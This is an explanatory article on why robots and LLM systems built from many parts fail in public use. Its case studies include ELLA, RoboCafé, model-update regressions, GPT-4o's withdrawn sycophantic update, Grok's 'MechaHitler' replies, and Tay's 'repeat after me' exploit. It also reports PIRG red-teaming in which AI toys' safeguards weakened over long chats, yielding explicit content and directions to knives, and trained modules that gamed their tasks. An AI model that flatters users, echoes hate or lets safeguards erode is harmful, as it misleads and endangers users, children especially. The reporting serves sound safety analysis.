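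Real robots have similar gaps between working parts. Axelsson and colleagues describe a robot that recommended wine in a supermarket. It recommended a wine to one customer, showing a picture and giving general information about it. The customer then asked where to find the wine, an obvious next question that the designers had not provided for. The robot knew only the general category, which left two shelves to search. The customer complained, ignored the recommendation and picked another bottle.

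Alice once had similar trouble after its host asked to be told when the manager of the research consortium arrived. The robot recognised the manager from a photograph, but delivered the message about ninety seconds after the two men had started talking. The software stored the request and the event that should trigger the message, but not why the host wanted to know.

A list of component errors would therefore leave out some failures that visitors notice. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, 2025) presents 16 hours of conversations with robots that use language models. The data has one label for errors from the system's point of view and another for moments when the person seemed to want to correct a mismatch between the robot's behaviour and what they had expected. The girl's exchange with the robot at the museum would probably get the second label even if an engineer saw no reason for the first.

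### Five components over ten turns

Ordinary component errors add up quickly too. Suppose that each of the museum robot's five components works correctly on 97% of turns. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one component doesn't change the chance of an error in another or on a later turn, then:

chance of a turn without errors = 0.97⁵ ≈ 86%

chance of ten turns without errors = 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

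Making one of the five components perfect would raise the share of ten-turn conversations without errors from 22% to only 30%. To reach 90%, each component would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

In practice, errors are not independent, so engineers can conclude much less from the 97% figures alone. The share of turns without an error could be anywhere from 85%, if no two components ever failed on the same turn, to 97%, if all five always failed together. For ten-turn conversations, the share without errors could be anywhere from 0 to 97%.

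One reason is that components share their surroundings. In a crowded hall, noise interferes with the microphones and people block the cameras. Suppose each component is right 99.5% of the time when the hall is quiet and 94.5% when it is crowded, and half of the conversations take place in each condition. Each component is still right 97% of the time on average. But 78% of the quiet conversations have no errors, compared with 6% of the crowded ones, which makes 42% overall. An engineer who multiplied the averages would predict 22%, which is too low for the quiet hall and too high for the crowded one.

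An error in one component can also cause errors in the next. After the recogniser wrote "clogs", the router had little chance of choosing the script. The router might be right 97% of the time when engineers test it separately on correct transcripts, but that figure doesn't apply to transcripts with mistakes.

Some recognition errors don't affect the robot's reply. If the recogniser had written "where are the clock", the script could still have given the right directions, because ChatScript matches words in their basic form. A language model with a list of exhibits in its prompt might also interpret "clogs" as "clocks". Other errors have larger effects, especially when a single word decides what happens next. If a robot asks whether to continue and mishears "yes" as "no", the conversation ends.

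### ELLA, a storytelling robot in ten homes

Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ELLA*, found errors of both kinds when ten children aged four to six had a storytelling robot at home for eight days. ELLA was designed to teach each child four words that the parents had chosen. It combines scripted and learned parts in the following way:

1. Before the robot arrives, a language model writes the stories and three questions about each one. The researchers read all of them.
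2. During a session, the robot follows a fixed order. It greets the child, tells a story, asks the questions and offers another story, up to four a day.
3. When the child answers, the software waits for 1.5 seconds of silence, or less if a detector judges that the answer is complete.
4. A second language model chooses a teaching strategy and writes a reply. It also selects facial expressions and gestures from a fixed set.
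5. A third model checks the reply. If it finds unsafe content, the second model has to write a new one.

Because the conversation followed a scripted order, some speech recognition errors had large effects. In one home, a girl asked for another story, but the recogniser failed and the robot said goodbye and shut down. She turned to her parent, who explained that the robot "must be really tired". A boy who missed an extra story because of a recognition error told the researchers that the robot, ELLA, "doesn't want to talk to me". In other cases, a child answered correctly and the robot replied as if the answer were wrong.

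These errors were especially common when other people were talking, because ELLA couldn't tell one speaker from another. Recognition errors, background noise and rambling answers also made the model's teaching strategies inconsistent, so they did not always work as the researchers intended. Component tests in a quiet laboratory would not have shown how these conditions affected the teaching.

Another child was listening to a story about a pink axolotl named Lottie, with "gumption" as the word to learn. When ELLA asked whether she had liked the story, she said yes, told the robot to hold on and ran off to fetch her toy axolotl. ELLA went on to the next question. The child called from far away, "Hold on Ella. Please." The robot replied, "Hmm, I see you're thinking about Lottie's gumption." Each plan the model produces contains at least one thing to say, so the robot apparently couldn't just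 wait. The reply was friendly and on topic, and would have looked reasonable to someone who didn't know the child had left.

Even a mechanical fault could affect the conversation. ELLA tilts its head to show that it has heard an answer and is preparing a reply. In some sessions a loose cable cut power to the motors, so the head didn't move, and the child repeated her answers because she wasn't sure the robot had heard them.

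The families fixed some of the problems themselves. They moved the robot to a quieter room and hushed siblings, and the children spoke more slowly and loudly. On average, the children recognised 2.6 more of their four words at the end than at the beginning. There was no comparison group, so other ways of teaching might have worked as well or better. Still, the result suggests that a robot can be useful even if many of its conversations contain errors.

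### How far a script can narrow a model's range

ELLA's stories illustrate the case for hybrid systems. A language model wrote them, so nobody could predict what they would contain, but once the researchers had read them, they knew the text of every story a child could hear. They also removed requests for risky demonstrations, such as asking a child to show how to do a somersault. The live replies were not fixed in advance, although the researchers found no unsafe or inappropriate content in the logs.

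Approved actions narrow the range of physical behaviour in a similar way. In a demonstration without a robot, Khalastchi's team asked ChatGPT for a plan to "ram Bob", and it produced a plausible sequence of approaching him and driving. Alice's software would have blocked such a plan because it could perform only behaviour its developers had approved. An engineer can test 20 approved actions one at a time, which makes it easier to predict the range of things the robot might do. Predicting exactly what it will do is not much easier, because the model may still choose the wrong action.

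A scripted part sets a firm limit only if all output of a given kind has to pass through it. The museum robot can make only the gestures in its library, but its words come straight from the model. Restricting a robot's actions but not its words makes false promises more likely, because the robot can offer to do many things that its script can't carry out.

Khalastchi describes Alice's approved list as brittle and laborious to extend. Alice refuses any useful request that nobody has thought of, and every new action needs code, a description for the model and checks against the existing actions.

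The connections between parts may cause much of the trouble, and a single learned system, trained to go from sound and pictures to speech and movement, would avoid some of it. It would have no router to misdirect an input, and it might have learned that people usually say "no worries" before they turn away. But it would still need current information about the situation, and separate software might still carry out its movements in a different order. Faults would also be harder to trace, because engineers would have fewer separate parts to inspect. Alice's developers could check which piece of code had responded to an event, when and why, and they worked out why it had seemed to sulk.

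A script also gives a robot a known fallback. If MENTOR-1 loses its internet connection, it plays the saved talk closest to the requested one, and it always carries a basic human-written version. For directions, opening times and emergencies, where a wrong answer is worse than a dull one, a museum would do well to use the script first and the model only when the script has no answer. This still depends on the router, which in the museum example sent a question about directions to the model because of one misheard word.

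## How updates and stored memories change a robot after testing

Suppose the museum's engineers add "clogs" to the router's list, ask the robot 500 questions and judge 490 of the answers acceptable. That 98% result applies to the version they tested, including its script, prompt, language model, speech recogniser and everything the robot had stored. Any of these may have changed a month later, even though the robot looks the same.

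| Kind of change | Example at the museum | When the team learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by the team | a writer adds a line about the new café to the prompt | beforehand |
| Update by an outside supplier | the company that hosts the speech recogniser replaces it | beforehand, if the supplier announces it |
| Live information from the internet | the robot looks up the weather and finds a storm warning | usually afterwards |
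| Memory stored from use | the robot saves a visitor's remark that the dinosaur's name is Gerald | usually afterwards |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that when a supplier updates a language model, the developers who rent it may not notice a fault until their users complain. It recommends pinning the model where possible, which means asking the supplier for one fixed version.

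### Entanglement

In systems that contain learned components, a change to one part is hard to judge because it often makes other parts work less well. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, attributes this to entanglement, meaning that each learned part depends on how the others behave, and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper's basic example is a single model with many inputs. If the values of one input change and the model is trained again, it may give different weights to all its other inputs.

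Correcting an error in one component can make the whole robot work less well. Suppose the museum's speech recogniser reports 90% confidence in a group of transcripts, of which only 80% are right. The engineers found by trial that the robot works well if it asks visitors to repeat themselves whenever the confidence is below 85%. The supplier then corrects the figures, so the same transcripts arrive with a confidence of 80%. The robot now asks all these visitors to repeat themselves, although it heard four out of five of them correctly. Sculley and colleagues describe the same problem with a learned component in place of the engineers' 85% limit, because such a component adapts to the errors in its input during training.

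A system can get worse when one of its parts makes fewer errors. Suppose a robot greets anyone detected by at least one of its two face detectors. Each detector misses 10% of visitors, independently of the other, so the robot overlooks 1%. A new version of the first detector misses only 5%, but these are all people standing against a bright window, whom the second detector also misses, so the robot now overlooks 5% of visitors.

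One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of a part and replace it only after checking the new version. Sculley and colleagues note that frozen copies go out of date and that maintaining several versions takes work. A frozen speech recogniser might not recognise the name of the museum's next exhibition.

### A captioning system with three parts

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured what happens when individual parts improve. They studied a system that wrote captions for photographs in three steps:

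1. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
2. A sentence generator, which was a simple statistical language model, turned the words into 500 likely captions. It never received the picture.
3. A reranker compared the captions with the picture and chose one.

Building better versions of these parts would have taken a lot of work. Instead, the researchers paid people online to correct each part's output for 1,000 pictures, and passed the corrected output to the next part. They then had people judge the final captions. The corrections and judgements cost $1,850 in total.

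| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| none | 57.8% |
| detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| detector, activities and objects | 68.0% |
| sentence generator | 59.3% |
| reranker | 73.6% |
| all three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities did not help. The drop of 0.7 points, or seven captions in a thousand, is too small to show that the corrections did harm overall. The researchers attributed the lack of improvement to the sentence generator, which couldn't always form a sensible sentence from a correct list and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office".

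In one case, the detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Removing that word made the caption worse. The sentence generator gave a low probability to a bear in glasses, so it produced a caption about a person.

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. Correcting the three parts separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, and correcting them all together gained 29.1. An engineer who had measured each separate gain could therefore have predicted the combined gain quite well, but not which pictures would get worse captions.

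Parts built on recent language models show similar effects. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) reports a test in which each stage of a design process used the model that had scored best at that stage. The share of designs that succeeded from start to finish did not rise, and at one stage the mixture did worse than any single model used throughout. The researchers suspect that one model's output was in a form that did not suit the next model.

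Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model, including tools, a working memory and an instruction to review its own answers. Whether an addition helped depended on the model. On a question-answering test scored from 0 to 1, adding the review instruction to a small Llama model with tools lowered its average score over ten runs from 0.233 to 0.193. For a Llama model about nine times as large, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, though Liu ran that comparison only once. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all the combinations Liu compared scored almost the same. If a team leaves out the review step because it lowered scores in careful tests on one model, the step may no longer lower them after the team switches to another model.

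When developers train several modules together, the modules may also stop doing their assigned tasks. Cao and Srinivasan (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained a system in which one module was supposed to split a question into smaller ones for another to solve. Accuracy rose, but largely because the first module embedded the answer in the smaller questions. When the researchers restricted it to its assigned role, 86% of the gain disappeared. In a second system, a module that was supposed to answer from documents it received relied instead on what it had learned in training. A museum robot with that fault could give the right closing time in every test, then keep giving the old time after the museum had changed its hours and updated the document.

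### When a supplier replaces the language model

A new model can be better on average than the old one and still get some questions wrong that the old one got right. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) call each of these errors a negative flip.

Suppose the museum robot's old model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and the new one answers 85. The new model may have got 72 of the same 80 right, plus 13 of the 20 that the old one missed. The score has gone up by five points, but the robot now gives wrong answers to eight questions that the engineers had seen it answer correctly. If one of the eight is about the fire exit, the museum may prefer the old model.

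A museum visitor could ask a robot the question that Sheng and Lu put to two versions of the open model Qwen, which was to name the loudest animal on Earth. The older version gave the expected answer, "blue whale", and the newer one said "howler monkey". Sheng and Lu also compared the old and new models in five updates on a set of programming problems. The old models each solved between 43 and 125 problems, and in each update the new model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems the old one had solved. The models always chose the most probable token, so random draws can't explain these changes.

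The researchers also looked for a way to predict which answers would flip after an update. The old model's low confidence in an answer did not fully explain the flips, and no other measure worked best for every task and update. All the models were small and free to download, with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts). The rates may be different for large hosted models.

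The loss also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 produced a loss of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Reverting to the older model can cause a larger loss. With the first prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

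Such losses also occur in working products. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search program whose prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% of them with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. These losses are small, and the developers had adjusted the prompts to the old model until nothing failed, which partly explains its perfect score.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

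In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too agreeable. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One was a new reward signal, which scores replies during training much as a scoring rule rewards a simulated robot for staying upright. The signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them.

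Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a problem. Suppose a robot's existing signals favour a frank reply over a flattering one by 2 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.8 points towards flattery. The frank reply still leads by 1.2 points after one change and by 0.4 after two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.4, although testing each change separately would not have revealed a problem.

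Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured excessive agreement. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Those reactions were a poor check for excessive agreement, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

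The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about the dates. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer account, it says that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and does not describe retraining the model without each change in turn, which would have been a much stronger test.

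### Grok's old instructions

A model's replies can change a great deal without retraining. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) passed problems along a chain of four language-model stages and measured how much accuracy the chain lost when its stages no longer had access to the original problem. When they rewrote the instruction for one stage, the loss for one model rose from 4.5 to 36.5 percentage points.

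Written instructions contributed to a much more public failure on 8 July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok replies to posts on the social network X when people tag it. The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the explanation that xAI published a few days later.

According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July changed code that prepared Grok's input. By mistake, the new code added instructions that the company no longer used. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m., after the update had been active for 16 hours.

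To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether a fault goes away. They identified three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply just like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

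The second and third instructions could easily appear in a museum robot's prompt. On X, they led Grok to match the tone of the threads it replied to, including those full of hate speech.

xAI says that it normally tests a new model by itself, then connects it to Grok's prompt and tools and tests the combination on the range of people who use X. It does not say whether the update of 7 July went through these tests. Afterwards it deleted the old instructions, replayed the posts that had set off the bad replies, and added further checks before release.

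Unused code is a known hazard. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

Two facts complicate xAI's account. First, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company had already changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Second, xAI called the fault independent of the underlying language model, but Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the prompt, and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*).

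Both explanations can be partly right. An ablation can show that one model stops producing a kind of reply when a line is removed, but not that a different model would have reacted to the line in the same way. xAI's evidence about the three lines is still better than OpenAI's evidence about its reward signals, because xAI's engineers could remove a line and see the result immediately.

Team members sometimes make edits without permission. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up false claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt.

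### Live information from the internet

A week after the July failure, xAI described a second way that Grok had come to call itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement about Grok 4, its newest model at the time. The model had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about the name. The meme came from news about the first failure, so a test a month earlier could not have revealed this problem.

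When people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that. xAI changed the prompt to require independent analysis, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

Live information can affect a scripted robot too. Goertzel told Quartz in 2017 that Sophia's chatbot chose among prewritten responses based partly on facts from the internet, such as the price of a cryptocurrency. This may be why Sophia asked Edwards about the Bitcoin bubble that year, though the interview doesn't confirm it.

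### Learning in use and stored memory

When people say that a robot "learned" something from a conversation, this can mean two things. One is learning in use, where the system adjusts the parameters of a learned component in response to what people say to it. The other is stored memory, where the software saves some text and puts it into a later prompt without changing the parameters.

If the museum robot has saved a note that the dinosaur's name is Gerald, an engineer can find and delete it, and the next prompt will be as it was before. If the robot instead learned the name by updating its model during use, the update slightly changed a great many parameters, so the engineers may have to go back to an older copy of the model and lose whatever else it has learned since.

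Stored memory is easier to inspect but still hard to test. If each of twenty notes may or may not be in the prompt, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or more than a million. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the excessive agreement worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Testers who always start with an empty memory would miss such cases.

As a robot's memory grows, an earlier test result can also stop being accurate, even if every entry in the memory is correct. If face recognition software has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely matching a stranger to any given stored face, a robot with 30 stored faces will misidentify about 3% of strangers. With 300 stored faces, the same software will misidentify about 26%.

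Companies can also collect conversations and use them to train the next version, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up data. The model then learns from use, but the company releases the change as an update and can test it first.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known warning about systems that learn in use, although it is a less clear case than people often assume. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 with the personality of a young woman. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* says that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

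At least some of those messages involved no learning. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) reports that when someone wrote "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever followed. A program can do that without changing its parameters or storing anything beyond the current message. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Engineers could have found the repeating function by reading the design, but the effect of thousands of hostile conversations on a model's parameters is much harder to predict. The reports don't establish how much repetition and learning each contributed.

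### Whether Sophia learns from its mistakes

Hanson Robotics says in its FAQ that Sophia "learns from every mistake that she makes" and chooses suitable facial expressions "without being programmed".

Goertzel told Quartz that machine learning fits Sophia's expressions to its speeches, which gives the second claim some support. But a component trained before a speech may not learn anything from the speech itself. The robot stored about 30 faces in 2019, and the company kept its chat history, but neither amounts to learning from mistakes.

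A robot can learn from every mistake only if it can detect every mistake. When Sophia answered the question about love by mentioning sex, it could not have learned much from the audience's laughter, because people also laugh at good jokes. If a writer read the chat history and added a better line about love, the robot's next answer would improve, but because the team had edited it, not because the robot had learned.

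Hanson Robotics may be using "learning" to mean that people read the logs and improve the script. That would be a sensible way to run a robot, but it wouldn't fix every mistake. The company could support the stronger claim by publishing a question Sophia once got wrong, the robot's later answer, and a record of everything that changed in between.

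## Why public settings bring situations nobody tested

The museum robot could pass the 500 test questions its engineers chose, run for a month without an update, and still end up in conversations the engineers had never tried. Visitors to the exhibition hall choose their own questions, partly in response to what the robot has just said.

### How a robot's replies change the questions it gets

A visitor's next question can depend on the robot's last answer, but a tester who works through a list asks the same next question whatever the robot says. Suppose a girl asks the museum robot what the oldest thing in the building is. If it says, "The dinosaur, at 66 million years," she may ask what the dinosaur ate. If it says, "The dinosaur, and he's my best friend," she may ask whether the robot gets lonely at night. Both questions could be on the engineers' list without having been tested after the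 answers that prompt them.

Engineers can replay recorded conversations instead of single questions, but this has the same weakness. A visitor in a recording might say "The second one, please" because the old version of the robot had offered her two tours. If the new version offers only one, her line no longer makes sense, and engineers learn very little from the robot's answer. If each recorded visitor line after the first had an 80% chance of fitting the new version's previous reply, all the lines in a conversation with ten visitor lines would fit only about 13% of the time (0.8⁹).

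The way a robot talks can also change what people ask it. Suppose the museum robot answers 98% of questions about directions correctly and 80% of all others. If nine out of ten questions are about directions, it is right 96% of the time. The team then makes its replies chattier, visitors chat back, and soon only half the questions are about directions. The robot is now right 89% of the time, although its accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed.

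### RoboCafé, a coffee robot on a campus

*RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the public behaves differently from what a robot's design assumes. The study used a robot arm that served coffee in a university building. A customer typed a name and an email address on a touchscreen, agreed to a recording, and chose a coffee. The robot then greeted the customer and made conversation while it prepared the drink, which usually took just under three minutes.

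RoboCafé handled each thing it heard as follows:

1. A speech recogniser turned the sound into text. The robot ignored the text if its camera found nobody in front of the counter.
2. A small language model running locally, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the text as being about the order, about the robot or small talk.
3. If someone had asked how the coffee was coming along, the software answered from the order record and the arm's current step.
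4. For everything else, the hosted model GPT-4o-mini wrote the reply. Its prompt included the order, up to 20 recent turns and the facial expression that the software had detected.

After each conversation, the local model wrote a short summary and stored it under the customer's email address so that the robot could greet them as a returning customer.

The design assumes one customer, one order and one conversation. Pineda and colleagues knew this was a simplification, and kept it partly to see how often people would go beyond it.

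The robot ran on weekdays for three weeks. The team excluded three of the 15 days because of its own mistakes, such as leaving the screen off or running outdated software. On the remaining 12 days, 108 customers placed 148 orders. The robot made small talk on six of those days and discussed only the order on the other six, when GPT-4o-mini also judged whether people were speaking to the robot.

### Companions and passers-by

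In 68 of the 148 orders, the customer was with other people more than half the time. Each of those orders involved at least two people, so the robot served more people in groups than alone. People in groups also talked to it much more.

| | Customer alone | Customer with company |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances the robot answered (median) | 2 | 8 |
| Words in those utterances (median) | 6 | 43 |
| Orders with any conversation | 65% | 87% |
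| Orders in which talk continued after the coffee was ready | 20% | 50% |

Company may not have made customers talk more, since talkative people may be more likely to bring friends. Either way, most of the speech the robot heard came when it could not tell who was speaking. Its software counted the people in view but did not use the count, and the dialogue system treated all speech as the customer's. If a customer waits silently for a decaf while a friend says, "I haven't slept for two days," the robot may sympathise with the customer instead of the friend and keep the remark in the customer's summary.

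Passers-by cause the same difficulty. On the small-talk days, the robot answered anything it heard while it could see a face, even if the speaker was passing behind the customer.

Pineda and colleagues conclude that such a robot needs a contextual interaction state, a record of who is taking part and in what role, which changes as people come and go. Software that separates voices would supply only part of this record, because it could detect that two people had spoken but not identify whether the second was a friend or a stranger.

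### Returning customers

Fifteen customers came back, and their return visits made up 40 of the 148 orders. RoboCafé failed to recognise the customer on 24 of those visits. It also once matched a customer to somebody else's email address.

The software looked up every address as intended, but people did not type the same address each time. In 41 orders, the name was junk or just initials, and six of the 15 returning customers gave a new name on every visit. The study does not report why. Some may have wanted privacy, and someone who only wants a coffee has little reason to type an email address carefully.

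One regular came on 12 days and typed different gibberish each time. The robot greeted this person as a new customer on every visit and stored summaries of their conversations under unrelated addresses. Eleven of the visits were returns, so this customer accounts for at least 11 of the 24 failures. Without this customer's visits, the robot would have recognised people on at least 55% of return visits instead of 40%. An engineer could hardly have predicted the 40% figure, because it depended so much on one person's habit.

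The researchers call the missing ability persistent person grounding. Before the robot uses anything it remembers about a person, it has to establish that it has met them. Face recognition might have worked better than email addresses, but the team decided against storing facial features in a public place because of concerns about consent. A robot that relies on what people type will sometimes treat regulars as strangers. It could also confuse two customers, which can be worse because it could mention one person's conversation to the other.

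Returning customers also talked less. The robot answered a median of six utterances on first visits and 0.5 on return visits, and half of the return visits included no conversation. The novelty may have worn off, but the drop could also be because three people made 22 of the 40 return visits, or because throughout the third week the robot talked only about the order and never started a conversation. Whatever the cause, a test with newcomers would have been a poor guide to how regulars used the robot.

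### When an encounter outlasts an order

One Wednesday, five people from the same group placed five orders within 16 minutes. One of them also accompanied the customer during three of the other orders. RoboCafé opened a new conversation for each order, so it could greet someone who had been standing at the counter all along as if they had just arrived.

To avoid this, a robot would need to track when an encounter starts, pauses, moves on and ends, separately from the orders placed during it. Pineda and colleagues call this explicit interaction life-cycle management. The arm's software would still have to track when one cup is finished and the next begins, but the conversation could continue across all five.

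In the third week, a customer turned off the robot's speaker, which was under the counter. They had found the volume knob on an earlier visit with a group. Once, they told the robot to stop speaking, then turned the knob while it was replying. They left the speaker off, so the robot was silent for later customers too.

RoboCafé kept recognising speech, writing replies and logging them as spoken. It could not have detected the silence through its conversation microphone, because it muted that microphone whenever it talked. Anyone reading only the log would have seen ordinary conversations. The researchers' fourth requirement, interaction observability, is that a system should check whether its actions reach people, as well as whether its components are running.

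These requirements come from problems with one robot, and the team has not yet reported a version that meets them. The customers were mostly students on one campus, and anyone who refused to be recorded could not order. The percentages could be very different at a railway station, where more people are in a hurry, or at a children's hospital, where people are younger and more anxious. At the café, the researchers had to watch the videos to identify customers and groups, because the logs did not record this. A company that runs a robot without video might never learn that the robot had greeted one regular as a stranger 12 times.

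Other public robots have had less cooperative visitors. Pineda and colleagues cite earlier work with robots in museums, shopping malls and a reception area, and on the street, in which people arrived in groups, played with the robots' abilities and used the robots for purposes their builders had not intended. Some people have teased public robots, blocked their way or abused them. Testers who want a robot to succeed are unlikely to think of everything such visitors will try.

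### Talking toys that researchers tried to break

A toy company has even less chance to observe its product in use, since children play with it at home. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) describe tests of such toys by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The group bought four toys that hold conversations using language models. One could not keep an internet connection for long enough to test. The others were:

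- Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen
- Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, unrelated to xAI's chatbot
- Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model

The testers were researchers, not children. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They asked about mature topics early in a conversation and again during conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They also told the toys that they wanted to leave.

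In short conversations, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence or refer the user to an adult, although Kumma often gave some information first. Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. More seriously, in longer conversations, after a researcher mentioned one sexual topic, Kumma discussed it in explicit detail, raised others unprompted, and ended its answers with questions that invited more. Each new topic gave the researcher something else to ask about, and the growing conversation influenced Kumma's next reply. Testing with a list of separate questions could have revealed the answers about knives, but would probably have missed this escalation.

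The other two toys avoided the problem in different ways. Curio's Grok stayed within its limits even in long conversations. Miko 3 usually retained nothing from one prompt to the next. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and then asked what it was, the toy could not answer. This makes Miko 3 a less engaging companion, but when it retains nothing, earlier prompts can't gradually lead it past its limits.

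Both toys did other unexpected things. Curio's Grok listened whenever it was on and joined in a nearby conversation. When a researcher said, "I want to play with my friends," Miko 3 started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the toy's makers meant this response to keep children playing, and a mismatched keyword seems just as possible an explanation.

The tests show what the toys can say, but not how often a child would hear it. The toys' answers to the same question varied, and the researchers present the answers they report as a sample, without rates. They also say a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way they did. PIRG campaigns on toy safety and had an interest in finding faults, but it published long extracts from the conversations, which are hard to dismiss. Even a rare failure matters in a toy that thousands of children may use every day.

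### The makers' responses and the 2026 tests

After the 2025 tests, OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. It changed Kumma after an internal safety audit (Combs, 2025).

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Miko 3 had also improved. R.J. Cross, who worked on both reports, says in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that the toy no longer clings to a user who wants to leave and that parents can switch off its chatbot. The makers could evidently fix particular faults once somebody had found them.

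Two other toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, failed. Both gave sexually explicit answers, and the panda also listed ten places to look for knives. Cross told KERO that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. A tester who stopped after 15 minutes could therefore have approved both toys.

The panda also had a long-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. Once its safeguards had weakened, restarting it did not restore them. A small child could therefore pick up the conversation where an older brother had left off the evening before.

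PIRG had found the same kind of fault in Alilo's bunny in 2025. That December, Alilo told NBC News it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG judged in 2026 that any changes Alilo had made were not enough. A safeguard against one kind of content may also do little against another. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that a toy called the Ebloma ILY Yeti generally avoided mature topics but suggested where to find dangerous objects.

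Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys that PIRG had criticised. Amazon told Denver7, as quoted in *Are AI toys safe for kids?*, that it had removed some products "to review claims", so the removals may be temporary.

### What looks and setting lead people to expect

An AI teddy bear looks suitable for a three-year-old, whichever language model generates its speech. In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to suspend sales of AI toys. They had found over 50 on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18, Daily Voice reports. Parents who judge the toy by its fur and the picture on the box will give it to a much younger child than that setting suggests.

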